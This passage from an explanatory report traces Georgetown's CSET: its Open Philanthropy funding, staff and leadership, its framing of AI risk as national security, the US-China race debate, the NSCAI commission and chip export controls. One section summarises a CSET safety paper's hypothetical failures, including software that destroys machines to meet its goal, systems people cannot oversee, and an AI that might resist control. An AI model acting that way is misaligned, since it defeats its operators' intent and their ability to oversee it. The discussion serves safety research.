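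The individual grant records are the best guide because they give exact amounts. They are consistent with CSET's 2023 annual report, which lists Open Philanthropy as having given more than $100 million. The next-largest donors listed, including Hewlett and the Musk Foundation, had each given between $1 million and $6 million. Based on the lowest and highest possible totals for all the other donors, Open Philanthropy appears to have supplied roughly 80 to 95 percent of CSET's donations by then.

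### Matheny leaves

In March 2021 Matheny left for the White House, where he took three posts dealing with technology and national security. FedScoop reported that Murdick became interim director. Open Philanthropy had said that Matheny's departure would make it reconsider its support, but five months later it recommended another $38.92 million. This came to about $13 million a year, more than the founding grant had provided annually.

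Open Philanthropy gave no public reason for continuing to fund CSET without Matheny. When it announced the $8 million grant in January 2021, it still named him as CSET's leader. The notice for the August grant, Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*, doesn't mention the leadership. Its only explanation is that the money would add to the original support, particularly for work on security and AI.

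CSET itself called the new grant a vote of confidence in its research and policy outcomes. Murdick told The Hoya (*CSET receives 42 million grant set to self fund through 2025*) that the first grant "was basically a risk", whereas the new one validated work that was already affecting policy. Open Philanthropy may well have thought so too, but a grantee naturally presents a renewal as praise.

Open Philanthropy may have privately decided that CSET no longer depended on one person. That would have been reasonable, because Murdick had helped found the center and had worked at IARPA himself, Toner was still there, and CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and 120 reports to judge it by.

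Still, the original grant was due to last until early 2024, so Open Philanthropy could have watched the new director for a year or two before committing more. CSET may have been growing faster than planned, as the extra $8 million in January suggests, and may have needed an early commitment to keep hiring. Or the warning about Matheny may have mattered less in practice than its wording implied. Without a published explanation, the renewal shows only that CSET kept its main funder after he left.

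### What the money built

CSET grew from two people in 2019 to 63 full-time staff in 2023. It had published more than 250 reports by then and added over 80 pieces of analysis in 2024, according to CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). A typical project took several months and produced a long report and a shorter piece, such as an op-ed, which gave the researchers a reason to contact officials. CSET also answered specific questions from government offices at short notice. It counted more than 300 briefings and eight testimonies in 2023.

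CSET's most unusual feature was its data team, which Toner said in 2019 would gather material for the analysts from research papers, investment records, job postings and résumés. CSET was betting that these sources contained a lot that intelligence agencies had overlooked because it was openly available.

For a 2025 study, CSET's researchers collected nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military and used language models to help analyze them. Toner told ChinaTalk that state-owned companies had won the largest contracts, but most of the awards had gone to private companies and universities. Schneider pointed out that one person with AI tools can now do work that used to need a team like CSET's. Toner replied that a larger team can validate its results and take on messier problems, such as recognizing that "Google London" and "DeepMind" both belong to Google in a huge dataset.

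The center also translates foreign documents, mostly Chinese, for its own analysts and for outsiders. By the end of 2023 it had translated 510 documents, including China's 14th Five-Year Plan and the industrial strategy "Made in China 2025", and had put 192 online. CSET's public papers are useful even to officials with access to secret material. Toner said government reports are often classified and hard to share, while anyone can pass on a link to a CSET paper.

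All these totals come from CSET and measure activity, which may have little to do with influence. Toner's examples of influence include a short explainer on the differences between generative AI, large language models and foundation models. A government agency deciding which term to use in an important policy document told CSET that the explainer had directly affected its choice.

Training people was the other main purpose. CSET hired early-career research fellows, usually with a graduate degree and a couple of years' research experience, and had them lead their own projects. Toner hoped that many would later work in government. By August 2021, former staff had jobs at the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress, and more than 70 Georgetown students had worked as research assistants. In 2024 CSET added a nine-week summer internship for students from historically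 Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions.

CSET became a grantmaker itself. Its Foundational Research Grants program, which Toner led, pays for technical work relevant to policy, such as ways to secure AI systems or let outsiders inspect them. In 2024, one grantee, the nonprofit OpenMined, arranged a test between Anthropic and the UK government using software that lets outside researchers examine a company's model without compromising privacy, security or trade secrets.

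The founders also wanted to show other think tanks a different way to work. Toner believes they succeeded, and points to RAND's large effort on emerging technology and to the translations and data graphics that CSIS now produces. But RAND is weak evidence that other think tanks adopted the model on its merits, because Matheny became RAND's president and Open Philanthropy funded it too.

### New leadership and new donors

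Murdick led CSET until September 2025 and is now a professor of the practice at Georgetown, where he works on how students can best collaborate with AI (Georgetown University, *Dewey Murdick*). Toner became interim executive director on September 2 (CSET, 2025). Georgetown University's *Helen Toner* now lists her as executive director, without "interim".

Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, took charge as CSET was adjusting to working without Open Philanthropy's money. She told ChinaTalk that she comes from the AI safety community, but that most of her team are not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that human-level AI is coming soon. She wanted CSET to do more work on the most advanced systems, partly because researchers can now study directly what they once had to speculate about. CSET held a workshop in July 2025 on AI that automates AI research.

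After a strategic review, CSET chose to focus on the American and Chinese technology industries, military and intelligence uses of AI, the security and governance of the most advanced models, and Project ATLAS, which uses language models to map scientific research. In the fall of 2025 it set up an advisory board, whose first six members were Lauren Bedula, Michael Brown, Michael Howard, Joel Meyer, Sarah Sewall and Alan Estevez, a former under secretary of commerce.

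Murdick said in 2023 that CSET would diversify its funding. CSET's latest annual report does not list Open Philanthropy among its donors for 2025. Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, each gave at least $1 million. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, gave between $100,000 and $1 million, as did Hewlett, the NobleReach Foundation and the Smith Richardson Foundation. Apple, the defense contractor Leidos and Nvidia, whose chip exports CSET studies, gave smaller amounts. Danzig, whose report had helped make the case for the center, also donated.

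These gifts total at least $2.4 million. CSET discloses only ranges, so the true total could be several times higher, but it would have to be about six times higher to match Open Philanthropy's grants, which averaged $14.6 million a year from 2019 to 2025.

The center's disclosures have also become less informative about its past. In 2023 it listed Open Philanthropy alone in a category for gifts above $100 million. In its 2024 report, it lowered the top category to $10 million and above, and CSET's *Funding Policy*, which lists past and recent donors, still uses that threshold. The current list shows that Open Philanthropy was the largest donor, but not that it paid for nearly everything in the early years.

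In September 2026, CSET advertised for someone to lead its research on national security uses of AI (CSET's *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*).

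## Presenting AI risk as a national security question

CSET presented the dangers of AI to officials as a national security issue, though its founders could have presented them in other ways. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) groups people who warn about AI by their motives. Some fear far-future dangers, some are alarmed by what chatbots and deepfakes already do, and others care about revenue or national security. Each group describes the risks in its own terms, which appeal to a different part of government.

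The language of ethics suits harms that people can already document, such as a hiring program that rejects women. It is less useful for a possible accident involving a system that nobody has built yet, because there is no victim to speak for.

Consumer protection treats AI as a product whose maker must test it, disclose its faults and pay for any damage. That works for a defective car, because the company and the courts still exist after a crash. But it barely covers military or intelligence systems, and no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

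The most candid option for people in the EA movement who feared that AI might kill everyone would have been to say so plainly, but a new think tank that did this would probably have lost much of its audience. Even writers who wanted more caution avoided such warnings. CNAS (2019) carried an excerpt from a *Foreign Affairs* article on the danger of rushing unsafe AI into use, and the excerpt included the line "there's no need to fear a robot uprising."

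Presenting AI risk as a national security question had practical advantages. Defense officials plan for unlikely disasters as part of their jobs, they have large budgets, and they don't need to believe in superintelligence to worry about a weapon that misfires. Toner told Wiblin and Harris in 2019 that the rise of China was a huge topic in the security world and that AI was easy to connect to it.

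Security language has the drawback of implying an opponent. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three accounts of AI risk, held by people who fear human extinction, accelerationists who want to unleash the technology, and scholars who study present harms. The security account combines the first group's fear of catastrophe with the second group's eagerness to get ahead, and these can conflict.

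It was already hard to describe AI's security risks without taking sides. Toner had taken part in the workshop behind a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, whose contributors wanted it to be something almost anyone in the world could support. A year later, she thought this would be much harder. The Chinese government was using AI in its surveillance of Muslims in Xinjiang, and the report's idea of "malicious use" did not include surveillance by states.

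### Danzig's case against relying on superiority

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, showed how to discuss the danger of accidents with people whose main concern was staying ahead. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he accepts that the US military has strong reasons to want better technology than any potential opponent. One reason is deterrence, since an enemy who expects to lose is less likely to attack. But deterrence only works on someone deciding whether to do harm, so it can't prevent a software error or a laboratory leak.

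Danzig expected complex, opaque and novel technologies to produce accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", which appear in a system as a whole but can't be found in any single part. His example was the First World War, which he saw as an emergent consequence of how countries had adapted to new technology. Similarly, two countries' early-warning systems could each work as designed and still push them toward a war that neither wanted.

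Danzig argues that technological superiority is not enough, and that pursuing it should be expected to add to the danger. New technology almost always spreads soon after its invention. As it spreads, more systems interact in more ways, and some of the new owners will have lower safety standards and less money for safety than the United States. Their accidents can hurt Americans too, because pathogens and computer viruses can cross borders.

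He also thought the usual remedy of keeping "humans in the loop" offered little benefit and would offer less over time. He recommended instead that the military plan for accidents as seriously as it plans for attacks. It should design systems to fail less badly, he said, and do so early, because insecure computer networks had shown how hard it is to fix a technology after everyone depends on it. His most demanding recommendation was to work with America's opponents on accident reporting, shared controls, contingency plans and treaties.

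Danzig admits that nobody can reliably estimate the risks he describes, so he can't tell officials how much of a technological lead to trade for how much safety. His evidence comes from nuclear weapons, aviation and digital systems, and AI could be easier or harder to control than any of them. Still, he didn't ask the military to give up its lead, which made his advice much easier to accept.

CNAS launched the report in June 2018 with a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a program manager from IARPA and a senior official from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Open Philanthropy paid for outreach about the report, which helped Danzig's argument reach Washington. Seven months after the launch, Open Philanthropy drew on that argument in its case for funding CSET and disclosed the outreach funding in a footnote on the grant page. Nothing suggests that it influenced Danzig's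 conclusions.

Open Philanthropy applied the argument to advanced AI. It thought some of the most important risks were accidents and emergent effects, such as arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a country attacks because it fears losing its weapons if it waits. The argument had an obvious appeal for a funder that didn't know whether faster or slower AI progress was safer, because better testing and better plans for accidents look useful whichever country is ahead.

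### Two CSET papers and what they asked for

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) addresses officials who might have to deal with AI failures without knowing how the technology works. It describes three kinds of failure and illustrates them with invented cases, most based on real incidents.

The first is a failure of robustness, in which unfamiliar input makes a system malfunction. In one scenario, an American missile-defense system mistakes glare over the Bering Strait for a series of launches and fires interceptors. Chinese radar detects the interceptors, and commanders, believing they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike. The scenario is close to what Danzig meant by an emergent effect.

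In a failure of specification, a system pursues a goal slightly different from the one its designers intended. For example, managers at a chip factory might tell their software to minimize unplanned outages on the packaging line. The software could do this by destroying the machines that make the chips, since a line with nothing to package would never start up and so never have an outage.

A failure of assurance means that people cannot adequately monitor or control the system. In Arnold and Toner's example, dispatchers watch a program send ambulances from all over New York to a few hospitals in Queens. They don't step in, because the program's strange decisions have always worked out before.

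A reader who had never heard of effective altruism could accept nearly all of the paper. Only two of its 12 cases involve the military, and the others involve things like power plants, taxis and a skin-cancer app. Arnold and Toner don't discuss human extinction. They come closest to discussing loss of control when they remark that an AI system might resist being controlled, possibly as a strategy it learned in training.

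The paper also repeats Danzig's warning about competition, but in more ordinary terms. It lists competitive pressure first among the factors that make accidents more likely, because such pressure can lead companies and militaries to use faulty systems or skimp on testing. Its example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which uses no machine learning. Boeing rushed to develop it to compete with Airbus, and two of the planes crashed, killing hundreds of people.

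*Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020) instead warned that China, Russia and other authoritarian powers were seeking an advantage through AI and exporting tools for surveillance and censorship. It proposed ten ways the United States and its allies could respond.

| | Arnold and Toner | Imbrie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Systems that fail by accident | AI in the service of authoritarian governments |
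| Research | Fund AI safety research | Run joint projects with allies, including on ways to verify critical systems |
| Standards | Build a national testbed and common tests | Lead allies in setting international testing rules |
| Information | Share reports of accidents and near misses | Stop leaks of sensitive technology; pool harmless data |
| Trade | No request | Screen foreign investment and restrict chip-related exports |
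| China | A possible partner, since it faces the same risks | A rival to keep dependent on imported AI chips |

An official could follow most of both lists without contradiction. Imbrie and colleagues also raised safety concerns, warning that competitors might rush to deploy military AI without enough testing, and that using it in early-warning and command systems could make war between major powers more likely. They wanted allied militaries to adopt common safety standards.

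The two papers are harder to reconcile on China. Countries can cooperate to prevent accidents while competing, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons, and Danzig wanted this. But China will probably be less willing to share reports of its own failures with a government that is trying to keep it dependent on foreign chips. Arnold and Toner discussed cooperation with China in one sentence, at the end of their recommendations.

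CSET also published a one-page memo of the alliance paper, Imbrie and Fedasiuk's *Collaborating with allies to shape the trajectory of artificial intelligence*. The memo keeps the paper's points on export controls, investment screening and shared data, but to fit on one page it drops all mention of safety and testing. That omission matters because busy officials are more likely to read one page than a full report. Still, one memo proves little about the center as a whole, which published a paper on accidents the following year.

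### Does talk of a race make one likelier?

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), by two Cambridge researchers, warned about this kind of language before CSET was founded. It distinguished the danger of a real race to develop AI from the danger of merely talking as if there were one. Both could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. If officials believe that a rival is about to win, careful testing seems optional to them, and the rival has a reason to hurry when it sees them hurrying.

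Some people in the security world agreed. The *Foreign Affairs* excerpt that CNAS published in 2019 argued that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems, not that the country would fall behind.

Ó hÉigeartaigh later went further, concluding that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors," as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the actual race as one among mostly American companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, puts much of the responsibility for this story on the tech industry. It gives the example of the investor Marc Andreessen,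 who wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance."

*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) finds that securitization, the practice of treating a subject as a matter of national security, largely drives talk of an AI cold war. If so, a think tank that raises AI with security officials may encourage such talk even when it advises caution.

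Whether China is racing depends on what "racing" means. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argued that military spending on AI was far too small to count as an arms race. The Wire China reports that China doesn't appear to be racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI. But William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, two of CSET's senior China specialists, argued that China was pursuing both AGI and practical applications, rejecting the popular view that it cares only about the latter.

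In September 2025, Toner told 80,000 Hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek was fully committed to AGI, but that she saw no good evidence that China's leaders were. Chinese also uses one term for both AGI and the more mundane "general-purpose AI", which adds to the confusion. On this evidence, Ó hÉigeartaigh is right to doubt that the two governments are racing to superintelligence, though China is competing in AI more generally.

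Defenders of the security framing can reply that Washington was going to worry about China anyway, and that someone with accurate information should take part in the discussion. Toner did argue against the idea of an AI race several times. In 2019 she thought talk of an AI arms race was premature. In 2023 she co-wrote a *Foreign Affairs* article arguing that fear of China was no reason to leave American AI unregulated. In 2025 she pointed out that a race has a finish line, after which second place is worthless, and that AI may never have one. There would be a finish line if the first system able to improve itself gave its owner a permanent lead. If AI instead keeps improving and spreads through the economy, the countries will go on competing, and a slight lead at any given moment will matter much less.

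These arguments show that Toner wasn't promoting a race, but not that the framing was harmless, because people who want a race can use research on rivals and chokepoints regardless of why it was written. Toner herself said that for several years "China bad" was one of the few things people in Washington could agree on, so a policy that promised to hurt China could win support without a clear goal.

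There is good evidence that people use the AI race with China to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down." *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that OpenAI also used the race to oppose rules on copyrighted material. According to Lawfare, supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws ran advertisements saying "we can't let China get the upper hand."

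None of this shows how much the argument influenced anyone, and companies with money at stake would surely have used it even if CSET had never existed. The claim that American talk pushes China to race has less support. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says only that China may come to feel compelled to race.

### Does catastrophe crowd out other harms?

Other critics object to the subject as well as the language. They argue that officials have limited attention, and that time spent on hypothetical disasters leaves less for biased software, surveillance and working conditions. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes this case and cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order mentions civil rights, labor and discrimination, but according to the essay, its most forceful parts deal with advanced models. The researcher Abeba Birhane told eolas Magazine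 that regulation increasingly focuses on "hypothetical risks" and on abstract measures such as compute thresholds.

These claims about what officials have neglected are hard to check. To show crowding out, a critic would need to find bills, hearings or enforcement cases on bias, privacy or labor that officials dropped or delayed because they had shifted their attention to catastrophic risks. An order that covers both kinds of harm is weak evidence of crowding out, even if it treats them unequally. Present harms might have received no more attention without the rest of the order, and public alarm about powerful AI may have made officials willing to act on AI at all.

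CSET's own safety paper doesn't fully support either side, since it covers bias as well as catastrophe. Arnold and Toner discuss police who arrested the wrong people because of faulty facial recognition, and a hospital algorithm that may have led to worse care for patients of color. In their first hypothetical case, a skin-cancer app works badly on dark skin because its makers trained it mainly on data from northern Europe, and hundreds of Black patients die.

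But it treats bias as a malfunction, which covers only some of the critics' concerns. A facial recognition system that identified everyone correctly would be even better at tracking a persecuted minority. If an employer fires a worker because AI does the job well, nothing has gone wrong in Arnold and Toner's sense. More safety research would do little about either problem.

The best evidence for the objection comes from the funder, Open Philanthropy. Berger and Oehlsen wrote in 2025 that regulation aimed at smaller-scale harms often struck them as too restrictive, and that they were typically skeptical of rules that would do little about worst-case risks. Open Philanthropy therefore doubted some of the laws that other advocates wanted, in addition to having different priorities. Its reason was that regulation should be proportionate to the risk, but someone whose main concern is bias in hiring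 could still fairly regard Open Philanthropy as an opponent on some bills.

Still, Open Philanthropy's doubts don't show that concern about catastrophe took over Washington's agenda. At the 2025 hearing, senators from both parties wanted to win against China. A moratorium on state AI laws would threaten rules about both discrimination and catastrophic accidents, so the industry's two groups of critics had the same opponent in that fight. Those who worry about present harms can fairly add, though, that the security framing helped make competition with China so prominent.

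### What survived by 2025 and 2026

CSET's Toner had warned the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission against trying to lock AI inside US borders. But in its 2024 report, according to *Against racing to AGI*, the commission urged Congress to create a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it first. The Trump administration then put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan. In a clip played on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race." Years of presenting its work in terms of security also did not protect effective altruism from attacks by administration officials in September 2026.

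Open Philanthropy's emphasis had changed too. When it made the case for CSET in 2019, it warned people who cared too much about staying ahead. Berger and Oehlsen's 2025 call for democracies to keep their lead could reassure those same people. The two positions are compatible, since Danzig also accepted the case for superiority.

Many of the specific safety proposals survived, often with a new justification. The bills that Berger and Oehlsen found valuable included the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a bipartisan proposal to make large developers adopt safety and security practices. CSET's (2025) comments to the government on the planned Action Plan combined measures against illegal technology transfer to China with better tests of AI models and common standards. CSET also asked again for reports of AI incidents, this time to encourage people to adopt the technology, whereas Arnold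 and Toner had wanted the reports in order to prevent accidents. CNAS (2025) says its technology program aims to "secure America's edge in emerging technologies" while managing the risks.

Changing the reason for a proposal matters when the old and new reasons conflict. An official who supports incident reporting because it helps adoption may want less of it if a report would frighten customers away. Otherwise the change can be harmless, since an incident database works the same way whether its supporters want safety or sales.

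Of Danzig's recommendations, working with opponents had made the least progress. In September 2025 Toner said that the US and Chinese governments were barely talking, let alone about AGI. She thought the groundwork was missing because neither government had a settled view on whether AGI was possible, how soon it might come or whether it was dangerous. The Chinese government had also learned to use talks as leverage, suspending them when angry and expecting something in return for resuming them.

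American diplomats had their own reasons for doubt, and Toner put a lot of the blame on China. In 2015 Xi Jinping agreed with President Obama to stop stealing American companies' trade secrets, but she said the consensus is that the theft resumed within months. When the two governments met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent people who specialized in handling Americans and knew almost nothing about the technology.

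She also doubted that the United States could keep its lead through secrecy. Asked whether it was on track to stop China from stealing its best models, she answered "No." Even if a model were stolen, a country with more computing power could get more out of it, so being first might have some value, though less than people who talk of a race assume. A dangerous system might also soon be running in a second country that had done none of the safety testing.

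## Advising an official commission, 2019–2021

CSET's director, Jason Matheny, also helped write official recommendations as one of 15 members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congress created the commission in August 2018, and it delivered its final report in March 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Critics who trace American chip policy to effective altruists often start with this commission, so it matters what Matheny and CSET contributed.

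### How a commission turns advice into law

Congress set up the commission through the annual defense authorization act and directed it to study national competitiveness, research, the workforce, ethics and the risks of military use. Congress and the executive branch chose the members. Senator Richard Burr, then the Republican chair of the Senate intelligence committee, nominated Matheny, according to *Jason Matheny has/had a position (Founding Director)*, an entry in LittleSis, a database of ties among powerful people. Choosing members this way gives a commission an audience in Congress before it has written anything.

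According to the preface to its *Final Report*, NSCAI published its advice in stages because AI was moving too fast for a single report. It released its first report in July 2019, interim reports that November and in October 2020, two quarterly memos, and several papers on COVID-19. Publishing continuously also meant that the commission had advice ready when the congressional committees wrote the next defense bill.

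The commission also drafted much of the text needed to carry out its proposals. The appendices listed in NSCAI's *The Final Report* include draft legislation and a table of recommended funding, and separate "Blueprints for Action" set out the steps for each part of the government. In NSCAI's *Chapter 14* (2021), the blueprint on protecting technology, the commission asked the president to issue an executive order and supplied principles to include in it. A congressional aide who liked a proposal could start from finished text, which was much more convenient than working from a think tank paper.

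As a federal advisory committee, the commission had to work partly in public. It streamed five plenary sessions, about 15 hours in all, and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. The commissioners reached consensus on the final report. It presents the recommendations as the whole commission's, so it doesn't show which ones Matheny proposed.

### What became law

Congress adopted several proposals from the commission's earlier reports in the defense act for fiscal year 2021, which took effect on January 1, 2021, two months before the final report came out. The commission had wanted the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to answer to the secretary of defense, but Congress put it under the deputy secretary. Congress also created a task force to plan a national research resource, which would give academic researchers the computing power and data that only large companies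 could afford.

The commission's call to revive American chip manufacturing also eventually succeeded, but many others had called for the same thing. In June 2020, legislators from both parties had introduced a bill to subsidize chip factories, and the 2021 defense act authorized the subsidies but did not fund them. Congress supplied the money in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, after a global chip shortage and heavy lobbying by the industry.

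A 2018 statute had already given the Commerce Department the authority to carry out the proposals on chip exports. The department used that authority in October 2022 to issue rules that went well beyond the equipment controls the commission had asked for.

The commission's call for an entirely new way of testing AI systems fared less well, at least at first. Two years later, the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023) quoted that call in its own study of the problem. The idea had lasted, but a second expert study did not amount to a working test program.

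### What CSET contributed

According to ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory that does research for the intelligence agencies, Congress appointed Matheny to the commission in 2018. Open Philanthropy recommended CSET's founding grant in January 2019, so his seat did not come from CSET or from the grant. The funder listed the seat among his qualifications when it explained the grant, and therefore knew that it was backing someone with a direct route to Congress.

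He held both positions for about two years and moved easily between them. In August 2020 he appeared on the *Eye on AI* podcast to explain the commission's recommendations on export controls and AI safety, and CSET's *Eye on AI* (2020) promoted the episode as news about the center's director. A month later he urged the House Budget Committee to support allied-coordinated export controls on the machines that make advanced chips.

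Apart from Matheny, CSET had little visible presence. NSCAI's *Interim Report* (November 2019) names 34 staff and 16 outside advisers, but none of Matheny's seven colleagues on CSET's founding team. One adviser, the retired Air Force general John Bansemer, worked for CSET and co-wrote its 2020 paper on automated cyberattacks. Other advisers included Paul Scharre and Elsa Kania of CNAS, which Open Philanthropy also funded, and Jeff Ding, a GovAI researcher who studied Chinese AI.

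The interim report also lists well over 100 organizations whose representatives had briefed the staff, including Georgetown University, RAND, OpenAI, Palantir, Lockheed Martin, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Georgetown's entry does not mention CSET.

The citations give a rough idea of how the commission used CSET's research. Four of the 70 notes in the following sample cite it.

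| Part of the commission's work | Notes | Citing CSET | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, November 2019, notes 1–36 | 36 | 2 | Immigration of AI workers |
| Draft final report, January 2021, notes 1–13 | 13 | 1 | Automated cyberattacks |
| Final report, summary of the chapter on reliable AI | 6 | 0 | – |
| Final report, summary of the chapter on protecting technology | 15 | 1 | Translation of a Chinese innovation strategy |

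The sample leaves out most of the commission's notes, including those in the chapter on chips, so it can't be used to calculate a total for the final report. Both citations in the interim report are to the same paper. The one in NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) is to the paper Bansemer co-wrote, in a note that also cites three other sources. Another note in the chapter on protecting technology cites Remco Zwetsloot, a CSET researcher, but for a paper published by Johns Hopkins.

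In this sample, the commission used CSET as a source of facts and translations. This work is useful and fits what CSET's founders said they wanted to provide. Such citations are weak evidence that CSET influenced the recommendations, since writers often look for a citation after deciding what to say.

### Staying two generations ahead

The commission's best-known goal was for the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. Each generation of manufacturing technology packs more transistors into the same space, and leading companies have usually taken two or three years to reach the next one.

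This line comes from the commission's final report of March 2021, though a widely shared article on effective altruists and chip policy places it in a 2019 report by the commission. The hardware section of the 2019 interim report supports controls on exports of chipmaking equipment but does not include this goal. The error makes the goal appear to date from CSET's first year, three years before the October 2022 rules. The commission published it about 19 months before the rules, when CSET had been writing about chips for more than a year.

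The correct date makes CSET's influence on this point more plausible, but the goal did not require much new thinking. WestExec, a Washington consultancy, quotes Work as saying that the United States already had a two-generation lead. He worried about Taiwan, where much of the world's advanced hardware is made. If China absorbed the island, he warned, the United States could go from two generations ahead to "maybe two generations behind." As part of the answer, the commission recommended building more factories at home, an idea that had support far beyond CSET.

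The commission's views overlapped much more closely with CSET's on holding rivals back, which is another way for a country to keep its lead. Imbrie and colleagues had proposed in 2020 that the United States and its allies keep China dependent on imported AI chips. In January 2021, CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021) set out the security benefits of that dependence. Two months later, NSCAI's *Chapter 14* said that export controls should slow competitors' efforts to build their own industries in sensitive technologies.

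Yet the commission had already taken the main step in November 2019, when it recommended that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which had about 90 percent of the chip equipment industry, all apply export controls. It warned that if the United States acted alone, it would hurt American companies, push research abroad and do nothing measurable to stop rivals from buying the machines. CSET did not publish Carrick Flynn's brief on export controls for AI until February 2020. Matheny could have brought unpublished CSET work to the commission before then, but anyone else who knew the industry could have given the same advice, and the commission had also consulted the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Commerce Department's export control bureau.

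By 2021 the commission's advice had become more detailed. It named two kinds of lithography machine, which print circuits onto silicon, and wanted all three governments to refuse by default any license to sell them to China. Such advice takes specialist knowledge, which CSET's chip researchers had.

### Testing and reliability

The commission's advice on testing resembles CSET's even more closely. By July 2019, CSET was already asking the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for a testbed and safety standards, so it clearly came first on that point. NSCAI's *Chapter 7* asked NIST to provide and regularly update standards, performance measures and tools for judging whether AI systems deserve confidence. The commission also wanted the military to test AI systems throughout their lives, and every important security agency to appoint a senior official for responsible AI.

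CSET's main paper on the subject, by Arnold and Toner, came out in July 2021, four months after the final report, so the published version could not have contributed to this.

The idea was also fairly common. Several commissioners were computer scientists who knew how badly machine learning can fail on unfamiliar data, and the interim report described safe and reliable AI as something everyone wanted. The commission also had a practical reason to favor better testing, one that had little to do with catastrophe. It wanted the military to use more AI, and it wrote that if AI systems were unpredictable, leaders would not adopt them and Congress would not pay for them.

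The concerns behind the CSET grant appear most clearly in the interim report's warning that countries might rush AI into use before it was ready, and that several systems could interact with "unpredictable and catastrophic" results. The note to this warning cites Danzig's *Technology Roulette*, for which Open Philanthropy had funded outreach, and a CNAS paper by Scharre and Michael Horowitz, both advisers to the commission. The commission also considered talks with China and Russia on AI safety, but it chose to concentrate on narrow AI rather than the human-level systems that most worried Open Philanthropy.

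### How much credit one commissioner can take

Schmidt deserves more credit than Matheny for the commission as a whole. He chaired it, presented its work to Congress and continued that work after the commission closed in October 2021. That month he founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on AI and national security. Yll Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became the think tank's chief executive, and Work joined its board.

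The staff also did a large share of the work. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari thanks full-time employees who had left important jobs, and agencies that had lent civilian and military personnel. He also reports that nearly everyone the commission consulted already agreed that AI was enormously powerful, that the country urgently needed to invest more in it, and that democratic principles should guide its use.

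The consensus on China was at least as strong. Congress had tightened the laws on export controls and foreign investment in 2018, before CSET existed. CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* described existing U.S. restrictions on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. Inside Defense observed that the commission viewed most of its findings in terms of competition with China, which was to be expected because Congress had told it to find ways to maintain America's advantage.

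Even so, it seems likely that Matheny improved the commission's recommendations on export controls and AI safety, the two subjects he discussed in public on its behalf. Officials who broadly agreed that America should compete with China still had to decide which machines to control and which allies to persuade, and a commissioner with a staff of chip researchers could be very useful there. The evidence is circumstantial, though, and it doesn't support the stronger claim that the recommendations would have been missing without him.

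It is also unclear whether Open Philanthropy should want credit for the whole report. In making its case for CSET, Open Philanthropy had warned against the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority. The commission called its report a strategy for "winning" the AI era and, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, described $40 billion for AI research as a modest down payment. According to FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast*, the main message was that the government should put AI to use quickly. The draft had included some caution, borrowing a basketball coach's advice to "be quick, but don't hurry."

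## Turning chip research into export controls

CSET's research on computer chips came closer to government action than its work on any other subject. Between December 2019 and June 2022, its researchers published a series of papers on China's dependence on foreign chip technology and how the United States could use that dependence. By the time the Commerce Department issued its export rules in October 2022, several former CSET staff had taken jobs in the White House.

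### Why the chip industry has chokepoints

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain controlled by so few firms or countries that they can cut others off. The chip supply chain has several because chips are extremely complicated to make. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) reports that a single chip often takes more than 1,000 steps and crosses borders 70 times or more before it reaches a customer.

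Engineers design a chip with special software, because nobody can draw billions of transistors by hand. A factory, or fab, then builds it on a disc of silicon. Deposition tools add a thin film, which the fab coats with a light-sensitive material. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate to print the circuit on the coating, and etching tools carve the pattern into the film below. The fab repeats this for dozens of layers. Another plant cuts the disc into chips, then tests and packages them.

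Khan and colleagues estimated each country's share of the main stages, mostly for 2019 and based on where companies have their headquarters.

| Stage | Share of industry's value | US | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
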